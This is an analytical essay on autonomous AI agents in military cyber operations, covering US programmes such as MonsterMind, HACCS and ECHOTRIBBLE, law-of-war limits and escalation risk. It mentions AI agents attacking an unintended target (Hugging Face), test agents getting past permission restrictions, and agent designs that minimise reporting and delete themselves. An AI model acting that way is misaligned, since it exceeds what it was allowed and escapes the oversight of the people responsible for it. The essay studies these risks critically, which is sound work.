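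| Disable the enemy's server | An enemy network | Response action | Separate mission order |
| Disable the server when it belongs to a hospital in a neutral country | A neutral network | Response action | Separate mission order, with a much weaker legal case |

Deception counts as internal defence only while it depends on what the intruder reads. If a stolen fake plan contains code that runs on the intruder's computer, the army has acted on a machine outside its network and needs a mission order. Even a fake without such code can have effects abroad, since an enemy who believes a false plan for an offensive might attack first.

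In the hospital case, the army doesn't need a response action if the hospital's staff give permission to disconnect the server or disconnect it themselves. Telephoning the hospital or its government might take an hour, though, and an agent that acts within seconds leaves no time for the call.

An agent that acts outside its own network also has to be right about more things. Suppose it is 95% sure that the laptop is infected, 90% sure that it has found the server controlling the malware, and 80% sure that the server has no civilian use. If these judgements are independent, it is only 68% sure of all three.

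US doctrine separates defence from attack by purpose. Disabling an enemy server is a response action if the aim is to stop an attack on friendly networks, and an offensive operation if the aim is to weaken the enemy, although the enemy sees the same disabled server in both cases.

The United States has made it easier to get approval for cyber operations abroad. The Congressional Research Service writes that a classified 2012 directive reportedly required several agencies to approve significant cyber operations, and that the guidance that replaced it in 2018 reportedly gives the head of Cyber Command more authority. Congress has also authorised "appropriate and proportional action" in foreign cyberspace against a continuing campaign of attacks on the United States. These changes allow people to decide faster, which weakens one of the reasons for leaving the decision to a machine.

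### MonsterMind and HACCS

In August 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked NSA secrets the year before, told Wired magazine about an NSA program code-named MonsterMind. *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces the key passage. The software would watch for traffic that looked like the start of a foreign cyberattack, block it from entering the country, and then "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

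Snowden's main objection was that attackers send their traffic through other countries. Somebody in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might retaliate by hitting a Russian hospital, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*. He also warned that the NSA would need access to virtually all private communications entering the United States from abroad.

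Most of the public evidence that MonsterMind existed comes from Snowden. The Monitor's report describes it as a plan still "in the works", and the NSA declined to discuss specifics, so the interview doesn't establish that anyone finished or used the program. Snowden also said in the interview that NSA hackers had accidentally disabled a major Syrian internet router in 2012, temporarily crippling internet access there. If so, people can also cause the kind of accident he feared from a machine.

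In 2017, DARPA announced Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS), a research programme against botnets. The agency wanted to identify networks that contained botnet malware, enter through known flaws without disrupting the networks, and release agents that would find and neutralise the malware on their own. It asked for strong evidence that these agents would be reliable and have few side effects.

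Most of the infected computers belong to people who don't know about the infection. If US forces cleaned such computers abroad without consent, that would count as a response action under US military doctrine. DARPA funds research and doesn't conduct operations, so HACCS is evidence of what the Pentagon wanted to be able to do.

Police have done similar work more slowly. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed the PlugX malware from about 4,200 US computers. The FBI had court warrants, tested the removal command beforehand and arranged for internet providers to notify the owners. There is usually time to get a warrant before acting against a botnet that has existed for years. HACCS's autonomy would matter more against malware that was about to do damage or was too widespread for human teams to handle.

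### ECHOTRIBBLE

ECHOTRIBBLE is the US Army's plan for agents that move through computer networks and neutralise targets. Stanciuc (2026) outlines the plan from public records in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*. Army Cyber Command's technology centre and a partner organisation, the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, presented it to companies and other organisations in June. According to the centre's website, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on systems with no network connection. Companies submitted 65 proposals, five presented theirs in October, and the organisers chose one on 8 October without naming the bidder.

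The June slides scheduled a prototype for about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. But there was still no contract when the organisers announced their choice. If development still takes six months, the prototype can't arrive before April 2027. In October, Markovic (2026) wrote in *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* that nobody outside the programme knew whether a working tool existed.

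The public records refer to "threats/targets", which could describe a defensive tool. The evidence that ECHOTRIBBLE is mainly for attack comes from a leaked question-and-answer document for contractors. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, reports that the document describes the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions, and that neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or completely, or deleting it. Operators could set triggers in advance to determine what the agents attack and where. The agents would report back as little as possible and delete themselves afterwards.

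This design makes agents hard to control, because the messages that could help a commander notice a mistake and stop it also give the enemy a chance to detect the agent. If an agent deletes itself, investigators may have no record of what it did unless it sent one first.

Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage. Lt. Gen. Eubank has spoken only about the command's agents in general. In October, Lawrence reported him as saying that their guardrails draw on lessons from both attacking and defending networks. The rule that people approve all of the agents' work applies to the agents the command has now, so it is compatible with requiring "minimal human oversight" for an agent the command wants. But that requirement suggests that the rule may not last.

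David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous AI a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous". Krueger leads a campaign for a moratorium on AI development, but there is separate evidence that AI systems can attack unintended targets, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no orders to attack it.

Two other experts raised more specific problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), which summarises Biddle's article. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked what path an agent would take to its target. If an enemy directed its attacks from a computer in an American water utility, the agent might disable the utility too. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, said that current public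 AI lacks the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. Anderson's concern is easier for the Army to test, because it can build a practice network that includes a water utility and count how often agents damage it, whereas no practice network can reveal every bad idea an agent might have in the field.

### What is known of other countries

The US cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to adopt agentic AI for "network defense and disruption", according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. But the United States publishes more about its plans than most states, so comparing countries by their published programmes would make it look further ahead, or more aggressive, than it may be.

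The most direct public evidence about China comes from a company, Anthropic, which attributed the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. If the attribution is right, hackers working for China have already delegated much of an intrusion to a commercial model. This evidence doesn't show that the Chinese armed forces have a counterpart to ECHOTRIBBLE, or that they let agents choose targets.

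Russia has released malware that it could not control afterwards. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the United States and its allies attribute to Russian military intelligence, spread by itself from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya followed fixed instructions, so it was automated, not autonomous. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that uses a language model to write some of its commands, a small step towards an autonomous attacker. The team linked the malware with moderate confidence to the Russian group APT28.

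NATO itself relies on its members to carry out offensive cyber operations. Britain's National Cyber Force published its principles in 2023, promising accountable, precise and calibrated operations. An agent that spreads unpredictably would be hard to reconcile with those principles, but they aren't evidence of how much autonomy the force's software has. The NATO research group's AICA design, which allows some offensive action, is a research proposal, not alliance policy.

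### Directive 3000.09 and its exception for cyberspace

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities".

That version was still the latest on 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite it, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The memorandum required the new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. The exception for cyberspace therefore applied until at least June 2026. Whether it still does depends on the rewrite, so the 2023 text is no longer a safe guide.

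The exception matters because the directive sets demanding requirements. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. An agent that reports home as little as possible would struggle to meet this last requirement.

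Deleting the exception might not bring every cyber weapon before those officials. The 2023 version exempts some autonomous weapons from the senior review if they use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and a lawyer might argue that disabling a server qualifies. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks. Internal cyber defence resembles this second group, so a directive that covered cyberspace could reasonably treat it more leniently than attack.

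Cyber weapons have remained subject to the law despite the exception. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon's policy is to apply the fundamental principles of the law of war to cyber operations. A 2011 act of Congress also subjects offensive cyber operations to the same legal regimes as physical weapons.

### Applying the law of war to an agent

The principle of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at military targets. An enemy server that controls malware on a brigade's laptops normally qualifies, because it contributes to the enemy's military action and disabling it brings a definite advantage.

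The hospital's server is different, even if it runs the same malware. Hospitals have special protection under the Geneva Conventions. They can lose it if somebody uses them for acts harmful to the enemy, but normally only after a warning that allows reasonable time to stop. A hospital whose staff don't know about the intruder may still be protected, and an agent that strikes within seconds gives no warning. The law of neutrality adds another obstacle. A state at war may not normally fight on neutral territory, although many lawyers accept an exception when the neutral government can't or won't stop the enemy from using that territory. Somebody has to ask the government first to find out whether it can and will act.

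Small error rates add up when an agent searches for its own target. If it passes through 200 civilian computers and has a 1% chance of mistaking each one for a military target, it has an 87% chance of making at least one mistake. An agent that acts on a single server chosen by a person takes that risk once.

The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose the enemy's server also handles a town's ambulance calls, and disabling it would interrupt that service for six hours. The attack might be proportionate if the server is about to crash drones that are protecting an evacuation, but would be disproportionate if the drones are in a warehouse. An agent might estimate the number of delayed ambulances quite well, but judging the military advantage requires information about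 what the drones are doing that day and how much it matters.

A commander could avoid the problem with a stricter rule, such as never touching a server that has any known civilian function. Software can follow such a rule far more reliably than it can weigh ambulances against drones. But the agent will then leave some lawful targets alone, and the rule fails if the agent doesn't discover a server's civilian function.

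The rules of distinction and proportionality govern "attacks", and states also disagree about what counts as one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers an operation an attack if it is designed to disable a computer. In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of international law in cyberspace, most of the experts required at least that restoring the computer would mean replacing physical parts. On that view, an agent that temporarily shut down a civilian payroll system might not have carried out an attack. Hospitals keep their special protection on either view.

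If an agent hits the wrong computer, the state that released it would find it hard to escape responsibility. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001) attribute the conduct of a state's armed forces to the state even when they exceed their orders. An agent is not a soldier, but soldiers deploy it, so the state would have a weak excuse if it said the software had not followed its instructions. Whether the state broke the law and whether any person committed a crime are separate questions. War crimes usually require intent or something close to it, so a state might owe compensation for damage that no individual can be convicted of causing.

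The same articles allow a state to answer another state's unlawful act with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, but only against the state responsible. An intruder's use of a server in the hospital's country doesn't by itself put that country's government in the wrong, so the army couldn't rely on countermeasures unless that government had failed in a duty of its own. The remaining excuse, necessity, requires a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest and no other way to avert it, and one infected brigade laptop would fall far short of that.

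### Human judgement or machine consistency

The ICRC argues that the law of war places obligations on people, who can't transfer them to a machine. The proportionality rule in particular depends on what a reasonable commander would have concluded, so it requires someone who understood the situation and could foresee the effects.

Since about 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually obey the law better than soldiers, because machines don't have to protect themselves and their decisions aren't distorted by fear or anger. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property.

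Arkin was writing about soldiers in physical danger, so the argument loses some force in cyberspace, where operators usually work far from the fighting. The NSA's survey of its operators found that they still get tired and frustrated, and a tired operator may forget to check a list of protected hospitals. An agent can check the list before every action. But if a hospital rents its server from a cloud company, the server's address may not be on the list, and a person who knows the region might realise this when the agent doesn't.

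The disagreement narrows if people choose the target and judge proportionality beforehand, while software carries out the decision and stops if the facts differ from what those people assumed. This works when the facts are few, as with one known server over the next ten minutes, but works badly when an agent spends weeks looking for targets in an unfamiliar network, because the commander can't have judged situations nobody foresaw. Limiting where an agent can operate and for how long may therefore do more for compliance than having a person approve each of hundreds of actions.

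### The escalation argument

Suppose two hostile states both let agents act outside their own networks. One state's agent finds spyware on an air-defence computer and disables the server that controls it. That server also carries the other state's military messages, so the other state's agent classifies the outage as the start of an attack and disables the first state's satellite terminals in return. By the time the leaders hear about it, both sides have lost communications and each fears that a missile strike is next.

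A machine-speed exchange between two states requires both to have agents that react quickly on foreign networks. It stops if either state confines its agents to internal measures or requires approval for anything beyond them. Machine-speed attack is already possible, but the US Army's approval rule keeps its agents out of such an exchange for now.

One side must also misread the other's intent, which is easy to imagine. The US manual's definition of "exploitation" covers both gathering intelligence and placing tools for a future attack. The intrusion looks the same to the victim in either case, so the victim has to guess its purpose. An agent would have to guess faster and with less knowledge of the political situation.

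The last condition is that leaders have no chance to intervene, which depends on how each state designs its agents. A state can build in a ten-minute wait before any action abroad, but some attacks will continue during the wait.

Escalation also requires each response to tend to be larger than the one before. Let *r* be the size of each response relative to the last. After *n* responses, the size is *r*ⁿ times that of the original act. If *r* is 1.2, the twentieth response is about 38 times as large as the original act. If *r* is 0.8, it is about 1% as large and the exchange dies out. Speed determines how soon the twentieth response comes, but its size depends on *r*, and the usual version of the argument gives no reason to expect *r* to exceed one.

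### The comparison with the flash crash

People who fear such a spiral often compare it with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The US market regulators' report traced the crash to a program selling a large quantity of futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date). The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster.

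The crash is good evidence that automated systems can produce a result none of their owners wanted before anyone understands it. It also shows that a pause can be valuable, since prices began to recover after the futures exchange's software halted trading for five seconds.

A cyber version is less likely to be as fast, because an agent needs a way into a particular enemy network before it can retaliate. Traders in a market can all respond to a price within milliseconds because they are already connected to the same exchange and have permission to trade there. Unless somebody prepared access earlier, getting into a network may take hours even for the best current models. A state that has prepared access to many networks could respond much faster.

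The comparison is less reassuring about how a spiral would end. No authority can halt two hostile states as an exchange can halt trading, and nobody can reverse the destruction of a database as the exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades of that afternoon. On the other hand, either state can stop its own side of a cyber conflict. Many traders did the equivalent in 2010 by switching off their programs, which made the crash worse by removing buyers.

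### What the record of cyber operations shows

Governments have rarely answered cyberattacks with military force. The best-known exception is Israel's bombing in May 2019 of a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness (2014) examined 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found cyber conflict in only 20, mostly of low severity. Cyber operations have sometimes substituted for force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down a US drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and US forces reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead.

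This record suggests that *r* has usually been below one. How well it applies to agents depends on why. One likely reason is secrecy, since a government that hasn't publicly admitted being attacked is under less pressure to retaliate. That would still be true if agents carried out the attack. Another is that striking back takes months of preparation, which capable agents could shorten. A third is that officials hesitated, consulted and chose a mild response. An agent with authority to respond would remove that step, so the record is least useful for judging the escalation risk from such agents, which is what worries critics.

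The number of operations also matters. Suppose 300 serious operations have taken place and none has led to a war. The risk of war from each operation is then probably below 1%. If agents raise the number to 10,000 a year, a risk of even 0.05% would mean about five wars a year on average. A record of 300 operations is too small to rule out that level of risk.

A war that breaks out between machines within seconds therefore seems unlikely, given the access and policies that states are known to have. A slower danger is more plausible, in which an agent damages a hospital or a nuclear command system and leaders have hours to respond but poor information about who did it and whether it was deliberate. Requiring approval for each action abroad would reduce this danger. The delay would do only modest harm, since a response action seldom has to happen within seconds if the defender can disconnect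 its own computers in the meantime.

### What applies to purely internal defence

An agent that only deletes malware and isolates computers on its own army's network does not violate another state's territory, choose foreign targets or take part in an exchange of attacks. The objections to MonsterMind and ECHOTRIBBLE, the legal difficulties with the neutral hospital and most of the escalation argument therefore don't apply to it. An army can accept all of these objections and still delegate decisions about its own network to an agent.

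An autonomous defence agent must be able to identify where its network ends. US forces use commercial networks and lease channels on foreign satellites, so an agent that blocks a channel might cut off an ally or a civilian. The US manual generally lets the owner of a network defend it, unless doing so would disrupt systems that are someone else's responsibility. The boundary can also move. If the enemy captures a drone and connects it to enemy computers, an agent on the drone that spreads to neighbouring machines to clean them may enter an enemy network without being ordered to.

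Internal measures can also worsen a crisis. If an agent isolates an early-warning computer because of a false positive, leaders lose information when they need it most, and an enemy who sees military systems go silent might think the other side is preparing for war. Commanders can apply the hospital commander's remedy here too, by deciding beforehand which systems an agent may not disconnect on its own.

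An army can use permissions to enforce much of the line between defence and attack. It can give its defending agents credentials only for its own machines and block their connections to everything else. The agents OpenAI was testing got past restrictions like these, so the army also needs an alarm, outside the agents' control, that goes off when one of them tries to connect to a foreign computer.
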